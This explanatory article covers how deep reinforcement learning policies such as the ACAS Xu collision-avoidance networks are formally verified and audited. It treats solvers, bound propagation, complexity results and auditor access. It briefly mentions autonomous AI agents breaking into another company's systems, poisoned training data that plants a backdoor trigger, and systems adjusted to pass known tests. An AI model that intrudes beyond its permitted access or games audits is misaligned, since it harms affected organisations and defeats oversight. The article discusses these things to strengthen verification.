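# Verifying and securing deep reinforcement learning policies in safety-critical applications

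## What is a deep reinforcement learning policy, and what is a guarantee about it?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning for problems in which each decision affects the next. A program acts, observes the result, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over the long run. The rule it learns for choosing actions based on what it observes is called its policy. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. Engineers have used the technique for games, robots and driving, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) lists medical uses in designing courses of treatment, automating diagnosis and managing disease.

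A high average score is enough for a policy that plays a game, but not for one that flies an aircraft or treats patients, because a policy can do well on average and still fail badly in a rare case. Whoever approves such a policy will want a guarantee, meaning a precise statement of what the policy will or will not do, backed by a proof or by statistical evidence with a known margin of error.

### States, actions and rewards

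The standard model of the task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything from the past that still matters. A policy gives an action for each state, or probabilities over actions. The return is the sum of rewards over time, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where a γ below 1 makes distant rewards count for less. The best policy has the highest expected return.

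If the designers know the transition probabilities, they need no learning at all. They can give every action in every state a score Q(s, a), the return to expect from taking a now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The scores satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) · max Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the next actions a′. Dynamic programming solves this equation by working through the states until the scores settle.

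Reinforcement learning is used when nobody can write the probabilities down. Q-learning, one of the basic methods, starts with an arbitrary score Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, then tries actions. After each step, it moves Q(s, a) a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted best score in the next state. The trials usually take place in a simulator because early policies perform badly. When no simulator is good enough, developers train policies on records of decisions other people made.

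A table with one score per state and action works only for small problems. Landers and Doryab put the number of chess states at about 10¹²⁰, and a continuous quantity such as distance has infinitely many values. A neural network replaces the table with a formula. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers, adds constants and applies a simple function to each result. The usual function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer outputs one score per action, and the policy takes the action with the best score.

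### ACAS Xu, a neural policy that nobody trained by trial and error

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a family of systems that detect a threatening aircraft and advise a manoeuvre. ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) credit its neural networks with spurring much of the research on neural network verification.

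Seven quantities describe an encounter between the aircraft carrying the system (the ownship) and another aircraft (the intruder): the distance between them, the angle to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The system then issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second).

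Engineers computed the policy behind these advisories by dynamic programming, not reinforcement learning (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018, *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). They modelled the encounter as an MDP (strictly, a partially observable one, because sensors are imperfect), and the resulting table of scores took up hundreds of gigabytes. They removed entries where neighbouring scores were similar, which left 120 million states, 600 million scores and a little over 2 gigabytes. That was still too large for certified avionics; Julian and colleagues estimated that anything under 120 megabytes would fit.

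Julian and colleagues trained a network to imitate the table using ordinary supervised learning. They repeatedly presented a state, compared the network's five outputs with the table's five scores, and adjusted the weights. The best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small numerical error can change the advice. With the usual squared-error measure, the network matched the table's turn advisories only 72 to 74 per cent of the time. When they raised the penalty for underrating the best advisory or overrating the others, agreement on turns rose to between 90 and 94 per cent.

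One large network fitted into 2.4 megabytes but took fifty times as long to evaluate as the table. Their remedy was to split the work among 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation and five previous advisories. The other five quantities are the inputs to each network. In the version that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, analysed, and that most later work uses, every network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units. (Julian and colleagues describe layers of 45 units and take the highest score as best, whereas in the networks of Katz and colleagues the lowest score wins.)

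The copy is close to the table but not identical. The first large network gave a different advisory at about 2 per cent of the table's states. In ten million simulated encounters, the final set of 45 networks had roughly the same near mid-air collision rate as the table (1.45 in 10,000 against 1.47), but reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often. Anything proved about the table would have to be proved again for the networks.

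ACAS Xu is an easy test case. It has few inputs, the physics of two aircraft in flight is well understood, and there is a reference table to compare with. Most policies that do come from reinforcement learning have none of these advantages. The ACAS Xu networks are also prototypes. RTCA (2020), the American standards body for avionics, has since issued performance standards for ACAS Xu equipment, and EUROCAE's *ED-275 Vol. I* is a European counterpart. A proof about the prototype networks does not apply to equipment built to those standards.

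### A clinician's decisions as an MDP

Treating an intensive-care patient with a severe infection and falling blood pressure can also be written as an MDP. Every few hours a doctor decides whether to order another test, give fluid, start or raise a drug that narrows the blood vessels, or wait. The state is the patient's age, vital signs, latest laboratory results and treatment so far. The actions are the tests and doses. The transition probabilities describe how such a patient responds, and the reward might be +1 for survival to discharge, −1 for death and a small deduction for each invasive test. Researchers have trained policies for sepsis, the life-threatening reaction to infection, in roughly this way.

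Each of those choices is harder to defend in medicine than in aviation. An aircraft's next position can be calculated from its speed and heading, but no comparable equation gives a patient's response to a drug. A hospital record may leave out something the doctor saw at the bedside, and then the Markov assumption fails. Setting the deduction for a test requires judging how much discomfort or risk a diagnosis is worth.

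Training also differs, because developers can't let a half-trained policy experiment on patients. They work instead from records, which show what happened after the treatments doctors chose but not what would have happened with the ones they rejected. Sicker patients also tend to receive more of a drug, so a careless analyst will mistake the drug for the cause of their deaths.

### The parts of a guarantee

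A guarantee needs to specify a property, a model of the environment, a list of assumptions and the guarantee's strength. If any of these is missing, it is hard to tell what is guaranteed.

The property is the precise statement to prove. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) writes a property of a network f as an implication: if the input x lies in a set X, then the output f(x) lies in a set Y. Two examples are "if the intruder is close and directly ahead, the advisory is never clear of conflict" and "the dose never exceeds the maximum for the patient's weight". Both are single-decision properties, which concern one evaluation of the network and need no model of what happens next. "The two aircraft never collide" is a closed-loop property because it depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them.

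Even a property of a single decision needs careful interpretation. Julian and colleagues describe how ACAS Xu allows for sensor error by using a filter that produces several possible states with weights, then picking the advisory with the best weighted total score. A proof about one evaluation of one network therefore covers only part of the computation that selects the advisory.

A closed-loop property must also specify the model and the assumptions. Bak and Tran assume that the intruder flies straight at constant speed. The ownship also keeps a constant speed, changes heading once a second, and follows each advisory exactly and immediately, with no sensor noise. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about ten nautical miles) apart. It counts as unsafe if they come within 500 feet horizontally when they have no vertical separation, which the analysis checks once per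 second. Bak and Tran chose these favourable conditions deliberately, reasoning that a system should be safe at least in an ideal world, and still found encounters that end in collision. A proof of safety under these assumptions would not have covered intruders that turn.

For the clinician, the weak part of the guarantee is the patient model. A proof that a policy never leaves blood pressure dangerously low for more than an hour would hold for simulated patients who respond as the model's equations specify. How far it held for patients on a ward would depend on how accurately those equations describe them.

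The last part of a guarantee is its strength. The strongest guarantee covers every case that the model and assumptions allow. When the environment involves chance, that may be impossible, and the best available result is a proven upper bound on the probability of failure. Landers and Doryab describe one method for finding such a bound, Bacci and Parker's MOSAIC. From a model of how often the hardware carries out an action other than the one commanded, it computes an upper bound on the probability of reaching a failure state within a set number of steps.

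Sampling gives a weaker guarantee. If 1.5 million independent simulated encounters passed without a failure, we could say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about two in a million. That claim applies only to encounters drawn the same way as the sample, and it may still be wrong. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) puts both proven probability bounds and sampling under the heading "probabilistic", so it helps to check which of the two a given result is.

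### Safety, stability, robustness and security

Safety means that nothing bad ever happens. For example, two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other, or a policy never prescribes a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy. A policy that never prescribes anything would meet the second requirement without being useful, so verifiers often pair safety with liveness, the requirement that something good eventually happens.

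Landers and Doryab define stability in terms of a region around a target state from which every path converges to the target. An automated controller that spaces arriving aircraft is stable if the gaps settle back to the required interval after a gust or a late turn. An insulin policy is stable if blood glucose returns to its target after a meal and stays there. A stable policy can still be unsafe, for example if glucose drops to a dangerous level on its way back to the target.

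Robustness to disturbance concerns errors in what the policy observes. Under the usual definition, a policy is robust at a state s₀ if it chooses the same action at every state within a margin ε of s₀. The advisory should not change from left to right because the radar misjudged the distance by fifty feet, and a dose should not change because a laboratory value moved within the error of the assay. The definition does not require the action to be a good one, so a policy that gives the same wrong dose across the whole margin still counts as robust.

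Security is concerned with attackers who want the policy to fail. An attacker might broadcast false position reports to push a drone off course, or alter a few entries in a patient's record to provoke an overdose. Verification and security overlap because a robustness proof that covers every disturbance up to size ε also covers malicious ones. But attackers aren't limited to disturbances that small. They may report an aircraft's position as miles from where it is, or tamper with the training records so that a particular combination of values later triggers a harmful action. Proofs about small input errors don't cover these attacks.

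### Testing, verification, soundness and completeness

Testing runs a policy on chosen cases, while verification either proves that a property holds in every case it covers or finds one where it fails. The developers of ACAS Xu's earlier decision logic ran 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues object that such simulations cannot show that networks with continuous inputs are free of faults. Even a grid of 100 values for each of five inputs has ten billion points per network and leaves gaps between them. Testing is still useful for finding faults, because a single failed test shows that a property does not hold.

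A verifier reports that a property holds, that it is violated, or that the answer is unknown. Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if every property it reports as holding does hold. A complete verifier never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist.

Many fast verifiers are incomplete because they use an over-approximation, a set that is certain to contain every true output and is easier to compute than the exact set. Take a network with two identical hidden units, both equal to ReLU(x), whose output is the first minus the second. The output is always zero. When x is between 0 and 1, a verifier that tracks only the range of each unit finds that both units also lie between 0 and 1, so it bounds the output between −1 and 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the output stays below 0.5. The verifier is still sound, but somebody has to split the input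 range or use a sharper method to finish the proof. This extra work is less serious than the error an unsound verifier can make, which is to approve an unsafe policy that could crash an aircraft.

Papers differ on whether a sound verifier's verdict of "violated" can be wrong. Under the definitions of Liu and colleagues, a sound but incomplete verifier may raise a false alarm, because its over-approximation can extend outside the permitted set while the true outputs stay inside. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which a sound verifier produces only genuine counterexamples. An engineer can check an alleged counterexample to a single-decision property by running the network on it, but there is no equally easy way to check a proof.

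An algorithm that is proven sound can become unsound when implemented in software. Katz and colleagues proved their algorithm sound and complete, but implemented it in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. They monitored the accumulated rounding error but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) adds that some verifiers rely on complex solvers whose internal shortcuts may also break soundness.

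## Why are such policies hard to verify and to audit?

Most deep RL policies would be hard to verify even if the verifier made no rounding errors. Verification takes a lot of computation, nobody has written down exactly what a good policy does, and the developer may refuse to show an outside auditor the network. A faster computer would not solve the last two problems.

### The number of cases inside a network

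For any given input, each ReLU unit is either on (it passes its number through) or off (it outputs zero). If we fix which units are on, the network becomes a chain of weighted sums, so its output is a linear function of its input. We can then use linear programming to check quickly whether any input with that on-off pattern breaks the property. But one ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which allows 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and a computer that checked a billion patterns a second would need more than 10⁷³ years to check them all.

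A good verifier avoids checking most on-off patterns of a network's units, because many never occur and it can rule out others in large groups. When Katz and colleagues tested the ACAS Xu networks, their longest chains of on-off guesses averaged between 21 and 69 units, depending on the property. Their program still timed out on four of the 45 networks for one property, and on the only network they tried for another.

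A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty altogether, because Katz and colleagues proved that finding a violation in a ReLU network is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is quick to check, here by running the network on the alleged bad input, and that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

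The proof turns a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. 3-SAT asks whether we can set a list of true-or-false variables so that every clause holds, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c". Write true as 1 and false as 0, so that "not c" becomes 1 − c. One ReLU unit then computes the clause:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

If at least one of the three terms is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and y is 1. If all three are 0, y is 0. The last layer adds up the y values of all n clauses, so the output equals n exactly when every clause holds. Now ask a verifier to prove that the output never reaches n. It finds a violation if and only if the formula has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also solve 3-SAT fast. (Katz and colleagues add a few more units to deal with inputs between 0 and 1.)

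This result concerns the worst-case network, and a particular policy may be much easier to verify. But an engineer can't count on a proof finishing in reasonable time.

A verdict of "violated" also doesn't show how often a policy breaks a rule, which may be at a single point or across half its inputs. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines a violation rate, the share of the inputs in question for which the network breaks the property. Its exact method uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a region contains any inputs that violate the property and any that satisfy it. If the region contains both, the method cuts it in half and repeats the check on each half. In the paper's small example, 8,951 of 10,201 grid points break the property, a rate of 87.7 per cent.

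Counting violations in this way is #P-complete. #P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem, which is at least as hard as deciding whether a solution exists. Marzari and colleagues reuse the 3-SAT construction, in which each solution of the formula matches one bad input, so counting the bad inputs also counts the solutions. They also offer a faster method that bounds the violation rate with a stated probability. Whether exact or bounded, the rate weights every input equally. Real encounters are concentrated in some regions of the input space, so a rate of 1 per cent could mean many more or far fewer failures than one in a hundred flights.

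### Small errors over many decisions

Verifying a single decision by a network with n units means checking up to 2ⁿ patterns in the worst case. Landers and Doryab explain that verifying t decisions in a row is like verifying one network with t × n units, which raises the worst case to 2ᵗⁿ patterns. For ten consecutive ACAS Xu advisories, that is 2³⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰³, patterns.

Each decision also affects the situations the policy faces next. When a collision avoidance policy turns left, it changes where the intruder appears a second later, whereas a network's label for one photograph has no effect on the next photograph. A treatment policy that gives less fluid than doctors usually do will have to treat patients in conditions that its training records rarely contain, so its accuracy on those records is weak evidence of how it will perform.

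Suppose a policy makes a mistake in one decision out of 10,000 and the mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one mistake in 1,000 decisions is then 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. At one decision a second, 1,000 decisions take less than 17 minutes.

Real mistakes are rarely independent, because a policy that is wrong in one state is often wrong in the next, similar state. For the same overall error rate, fewer flights contain a mistake than if mistakes were independent, but those flights contain several in a row. This can be worse, since a wrong turn usually does little harm if it lasts one second but can cause a collision if it lasts twenty. Proving robustness at each step doesn't solve the problem either. Marzari and colleagues note in their survey that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as small errors add up.

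### How much testing would be enough?

If a policy fails each trial with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no failures are observed, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n.

Aviation engineers commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Retraining produces a different policy, so testing would have to start again from zero.

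A thousand simulators, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would finish the testing in about four months. But more simulated hours won't reveal how the policy responds to a manoeuvre that real pilots sometimes make and the simulation leaves out. Hospitals have no good simulator for treatment policies. To show that a policy makes a serious error in fewer than one patient in 10,000, a hospital would have to treat 30,000 patients without such an error, and whenever a patient did badly, somebody would have to judge whether the policy was to blame.

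Judging whether an output is right is a problem for testing in general. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, point out that testing depends on an oracle, meaning some way of knowing the right output for a given input. Metamorphic testing doesn't require knowing the right output, because it only checks how outputs should relate to each other. For example, adding snow to a picture of a road should not change how a car steers. But a policy that steers the car off the road in the same way in both pictures would pass this test.

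### Requirements that are hard to write down

Conventional verification can show that a program computes the function in its specification. Landers and Doryab explain that this doesn't work for neural networks because developers use them for functions that nobody can write down, and so can at most list some properties the network should have.

Maximizing a reward does not ensure that a policy meets a safety requirement. Suppose a designer deducts 1 point for each alert and 10,000 points for each collision. The policy with the best score will not issue an alert that would reduce the chance of a collision by less than 1 in 10,000. A larger penalty for collisions lowers that threshold but does not remove it. By contrast, the requirement "never come within 500 feet" applies no matter how many alerts it takes to meet it. Training may also fail to find the policy with the best score, so even a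 perfect reward would not guarantee that the trained policy is safe.

Experts can also specify properties incorrectly. Katz and colleagues checked whether "clear of conflict" never receives the worst of the five scores when the intruder is far away and much slower than the ownship. Of the 36 networks they tested, 35 violated this property. The team later decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory.

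Engineers could at least state that property. They defined "far away and much slower" as a distance of at least 55,947.691 feet, an ownship speed of at least 1,145 feet per second and an intruder speed of at most 60 feet per second. "Good controlling" has no such definition. A controller must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, which is the easy part to formalise, but should also keep traffic moving, avoid overloading pilots with instructions and leave room for other people's mistakes. Two experienced controllers may disagree about which of two safe plans is better.

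In diagnosis, it can be impossible to specify which inputs a rule covers. The rule "If the X-ray shows pneumonia, report pneumonia" requires a definition, in pixel values, of every image that shows pneumonia, and that definition could replace the network. The right answer is also often the opinion of a panel of doctors, who may disagree. Verifiers therefore prove narrower properties, such as that a small change to the image does not change the diagnosis or that a dose stays below a maximum, but these do not guarantee that the policy treats patients well.

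### Memory and several agents

Some policies have a memory that they update at each step, which helps when the latest observation leaves something out, such as whether a patient's blood pressure has been rising or falling. The verifier then has to consider every memory state that some real history could produce, and nobody knows a simple way to describe that set. An over-approximation will include memory states that no history leads to, and these cause false alarms. According to the survey by Marzari and colleagues, finding all the unsafe memory states is at least as hard as the counting problems in the class #P, even for someone who already knows which states can occur. Policies built on transformers, the design behind current language models, are also difficult to verify because their calculations do not break up into linear pieces as those of a ReLU network do.

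When several policies act at once, the number of possible joint choices multiplies. Ten aircraft with five possible advisories each have 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, joint choices at every step. Checking each aircraft separately is not always enough. When two aircraft meet head-on, either could avoid the other by turning left or right. But if one turns left and the other turns right, both move to the same side and may still collide. Marzari and colleagues say it is an open question when separate checks are enough to ensure that the whole group is safe.

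### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor faces the same difficulties and also depends on the developer for access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. The last column of the table applies them to a policy.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Test chosen situations and estimate failure rates |
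| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as the score of each action | See how close the policy came to choosing differently |
| White-box | All the weights, and the ability to retrain the network | Attempt proofs and search efficiently for failures |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and internal test results | Examine the reward, the simulator and the patient records |

Auditing a policy depends on access to a simulator as well as to the network. An auditor who can query the network but has no simulator can see individual decisions but not where they lead. The methods that Mazouni and colleagues review differ in the access they require. Deep statistical model checking, which samples whole runs, treats the policy as a black box but needs an executable model of the task. The tool ProVe needs the weights but no model of the environment, and predicate abstraction needs both.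 A developer who withholds the weights or the simulator therefore limits what an auditor can establish.

Querying a policy, like any other form of testing, can reveal a fault but cannot rule one out. Casper and colleagues note that a finite number of queries guarantees nothing about a black-box system without additional assumptions, because two networks can agree on a million queries and differ on the next. One useful assumption is that the queries resemble real use, which gives the 3/n bound. Another is that the output cannot change much between neighbouring inputs, but confirming this usually requires access to the weights. Casper and colleagues add that black-box tests do not reliably find backdoors, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the system to pass them.

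In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every auditor should have at least query access, because it reveals no trade secrets, produces evidence that comes unmistakably from the system itself, and allows the same tests to be used after the developer changes the design. They accept that query access is not always sufficient, so they disagree with Casper and colleagues less than it first appears.

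Cen and Alur also treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting hypothesis works like a legal presumption. The choice of presumption matters a great deal when failures are rare. If a policy fails once in 100,000 decisions, an auditor who presumes that it is safe and makes 1,000 random queries will pass it 99 times out of 100. If the auditor presumes that it is unsafe, the developer needs about 300,000 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is no higher than one in 100,000. Presuming that a policy is unsafe is the sensible choice when it controls aircraft or treats patients.

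In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small networks as auditors and varied their size, their number of queries and how much access they had to the audited model. More queries and larger auditors helped more than deeper access when the task was to estimate whether a model treats two groups differently. Access was decisive when the task was to detect that a developer had swapped in the model's answer to a different input. Estimating a policy's average failure rate seems closer to the first task, and catching a developer who cheats is closer to the second. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments used small classifiers and, in a third task, language models.

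Access can also reduce the work an audit requires. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes audits in which the model's owner does much of the computation and the auditor checks part of it. If the auditor can choose the random numbers that drive a data generator, instead of only receiving samples, the audit needs roughly the square root of the original number of draws, for example 100 instead of 10,000. A simulator of aircraft encounters could serve as such a generator.

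In practice, auditors often get much less. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation after autonomous agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices working on seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

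Developers worry about leaks, and Casper and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the risk. The developer can run the auditor's analyses without handing over the weights, or let the auditor work in a secure room on site, as nuclear inspectors do. However, even an auditor who has the weights can miss some backdoors.

### Why weights cannot be traced to requirements

Auditors of conventional aviation software rely heavily on traceability. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, developers must connect the software's behaviour to documented requirements and show by testing that it meets each one. An inspector can then find the line of code that enforces a required maximum dose, for example, and ask why any line that serves no requirement is there.

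Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, and most help to compute the scores for all five advisories in a wide range of encounters. No particular group of weights contains a rule about intruders directly ahead. Changing one weight to correct an advisory may alter advisories elsewhere, and retraining can change them all. Checking that the tests have run every line of code doesn't help either, because the program that evaluates a network performs the same multiplications and additions for every input.

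An engineer can still link a requirement to a property and the property to a proof, as Katz and colleagues did when they showed that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain head-on encounters. The engineer can also document which data and which reward produced the weights. But there is no link in the other direction, from each part of the network to the requirement it serves, so an auditor has no direct way to rule out behaviour that nobody asked for.

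### Are people and conventional software verified any better?

A defender of neural policies could reply that nobody verifies air traffic controllers or doctors in this sense. They pass examinations, work under supervision and then make decisions that no one has proved safe. Conventional software is not fully verified either. The 3/n calculation applies to any system, and no manufacturer tests an autopilot for three billion hours before selling it. A network is even easier to verify in one respect, because a complete verifier will eventually settle any linear property of a ReLU network, whereas no algorithm can settle every question about every computer program.

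Autopilots and human controllers are trusted without complete proof that they are safe. This is a good reason not to demand such proof before a policy may be used at all, but a weaker reason to accept a policy on its test results. Engineers trust an autopilot partly because they can read the code, trace it to requirements and add independent backups, and only the backups are easy to apply to a neural policy. Examiners can generalise from a few cases because people resemble each other. A trainee controller who resolves fifty different air traffic conflicts well probably understands conflicts, while a network that does the same may still fail on another that looks similar to a person. A trainee can also ask for help, but an ordinary policy outputs an action even when the situation is unlike anything in its training.

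If ten thousand aircraft carry the same network, they all share its faults, and an attacker who finds one can use it against any of them. Human controllers, by contrast, make different mistakes at different times. But engineers can run a policy through a million identical encounters and examine every weight, which they can't do with a human controller. It is reasonable to ask developers to do this testing and inspection, and to ask for stronger evidence about a policy that acts alone in every aircraft than about one that makes suggestions to a controller.

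## How is a single decision of a policy verified?

To verify a single decision, a verifier needs only the network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs. It must find out whether any x in X gives an output f(x) in Y. Such an x is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds. (Liu and colleagues use Y for the permitted outputs. Most tools use the unsafe ones, which turns verification into a search.)

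### Stating the question

For ACAS Xu, X is usually a box, meaning a range for each of the five inputs. In one property that Katz and colleagues checked, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and flying towards the ownship. For this property, Y contains every output in which "clear of conflict" has the best of the five scores.

The same form also suits policies trained with reinforcement learning. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) studies Aurora, a policy that decides how fast a computer should send data over the internet. Its inputs are statistics about recently sent data, such as the share that was lost. One property is that Aurora should not slow down when no data is being lost and delays are close to their minimum. Amir and colleagues chose networking because its policies are of moderate size and each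 input has a clear meaning. A dosing policy whose inputs are laboratory values shares both features, unlike a policy whose inputs are scans.

A dose limit is slightly harder to state because the unsafe outputs depend on an input, the patient's weight. One solution is to add a connection to the network that copies the patient's weight to the output layer. "The dose exceeds 2 milligrams per kilogram" then becomes dose − 2 × weight > 0, which is a condition on outputs alone. The designers of an aircraft taxiing problem used this trick for VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verifiers (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

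A newer version of the competition's file format can also express properties that involve several evaluations of a network, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). For example, the property "a higher potassium reading never leads to a larger dose of potassium" compares the policy's doses for two patients.

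When the inputs are images, the set of possible inputs is hard to define in pixels. In the taxiing problem, where the policy steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera, the designers addressed this by placing a second network in front of the policy. It generates the camera image from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings. X is then a four-dimensional box instead of a set of images. The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, so it is of little use if real taxiways look different.

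### Searching for a counterexample

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

d = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

Suppose d measures how far the correct advisory is ahead of a dangerous one. The property is d > 0, so Y contains every d ≤ 0. The two ReLU terms add up to |x|, so d is at least 0.5 and the property holds. A verifier has to prove this without simplifying the terms to |x|.

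Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, treats the question as a set of constraints. The two ReLU outputs are a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x). Both lie between 0 and 1 because x lies between −1 and 1, and a counterexample needs a + b ≥ 1.5. Reluplex first ignores the link between each ReLU's input and output. The remaining constraints are linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for such constraints, might return x = 0, a = 1 and b = 0.5.

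Reluplex then tries to repair the broken links. Since a should equal ReLU(0) = 0, it can change x to 1, which makes a correct. But b should now be 0, and setting it to 0 brings the sum down to 1, which is too small. After several failed repairs of the same unit, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases:

- If the first unit is on, x is at least 0, so b = 0 and a would have to be at least 1.5. That is impossible.
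- If the first unit is off, a = 0 and b would have to be at least 1.5, which is also impossible.

No counterexample exists, so the property holds. Two units have four on-off patterns, but Reluplex needed only one split because fixing the first unit also determined the second. It postpones splitting in large networks for the same reason, and most of their units never have to be split.

Mixed-integer programming is another exact method. It gives each ReLU a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. If the unit's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output y satisfies

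y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 1 forces y = z, and δ = 0 forces y = 0. A general-purpose optimiser can then search for a counterexample, or for the smallest possible d.

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, still solves constraints of this kind. NeuralSAT, a newer tool, records each combination of on-off choices that leads to a contradiction and never tries it again, a technique borrowed from the solvers engineers use to check computer chips.

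### Bounding the outputs

A verifier can also compute an over-approximation of the outputs and compare it with Y, instead of looking for a counterexample. Marzari and colleagues call this the reachability setting in their survey. If the over-approximation does not overlap Y, the policy is safe on X. If the over-approximation lies wholly inside Y, every input in X violates the property. If it lies only partly inside Y, the result is unknown.

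The simplest over-approximation uses intervals. In the example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so d lies between −0.5 and 1.5, and the verdict is unknown. The true minimum is 0.5, but the intervals allow both units to equal 1 at once, which is impossible for any x.

Linear relaxation keeps track of how the units depend on the input. For a ReLU whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, it uses two straight lines:

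αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Here it gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When we add the two, x cancels and the sum is at most 1. So d ≥ 0.5, which proves the property without any splitting.

CROWN applies this idea to networks with many layers. It works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with its upper or lower line, depending on which one keeps the bound valid. The result is a linear function of the inputs that the true output never falls below. The minimum of this function over a box is easy to find, because it occurs where each input with a positive coefficient is at its low end and each input with a negative coefficient is at its high end. These steps are all matrix arithmetic, so they run fast on graphics processors. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes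 α to make the bound as tight as possible.

The bound can still be too loose. The earlier network subtracts one ReLU(x) from an identical one, so its output is always zero. If x now ranges between −1 and 1, the upper line for one unit and the best lower line for the other give an upper bound of 0.5, so linear relaxation cannot prove that the output stays below 0.4.

### Branch and bound

When the verdict is unknown, the verifier can use branch and bound. It splits X, tries again on each part, drops the parts it proves safe, and splits the others further. If we split the first example at x = 0, then on the right half ReLU(−x) is 0 and ReLU(x) is at most 1. Even plain intervals now give d ≥ 0.5, and the left half gives the same bound.

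Splitting also finds violations. If the constant is 0.9 instead of 1.5, so that d = 0.9 − |x|, the property fails near x = 1 and x = −1 but holds in the middle, so no over-approximation over the whole range can show whether it holds. On the piece from x = 0.95 to x = 1, however, interval bounds place d between −0.1 and −0.05, so every input in that piece violates the property. Most tools look for violations by running the network on inputs that seem likely to cause one before they compute any bounds.

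Splitting the inputs works well when a network has few of them. Halving each of the five ACAS Xu inputs once gives only 32 smaller boxes, but doing the same to an image with 3,072 numbers would give 2³⁰⁷². For networks with many inputs, verifiers instead split on whether a particular ReLU is on or off, as Reluplex does, and compute new bounds for each case. β-CROWN makes this efficient by building the on-off choices into the linear bounds, so the verifier does not need to solve a separate linear program for every case. The tool α,β-CROWN combines these methods and switches to mixed-integer programming for some small networks.

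### ACAS Xu, from days to seconds

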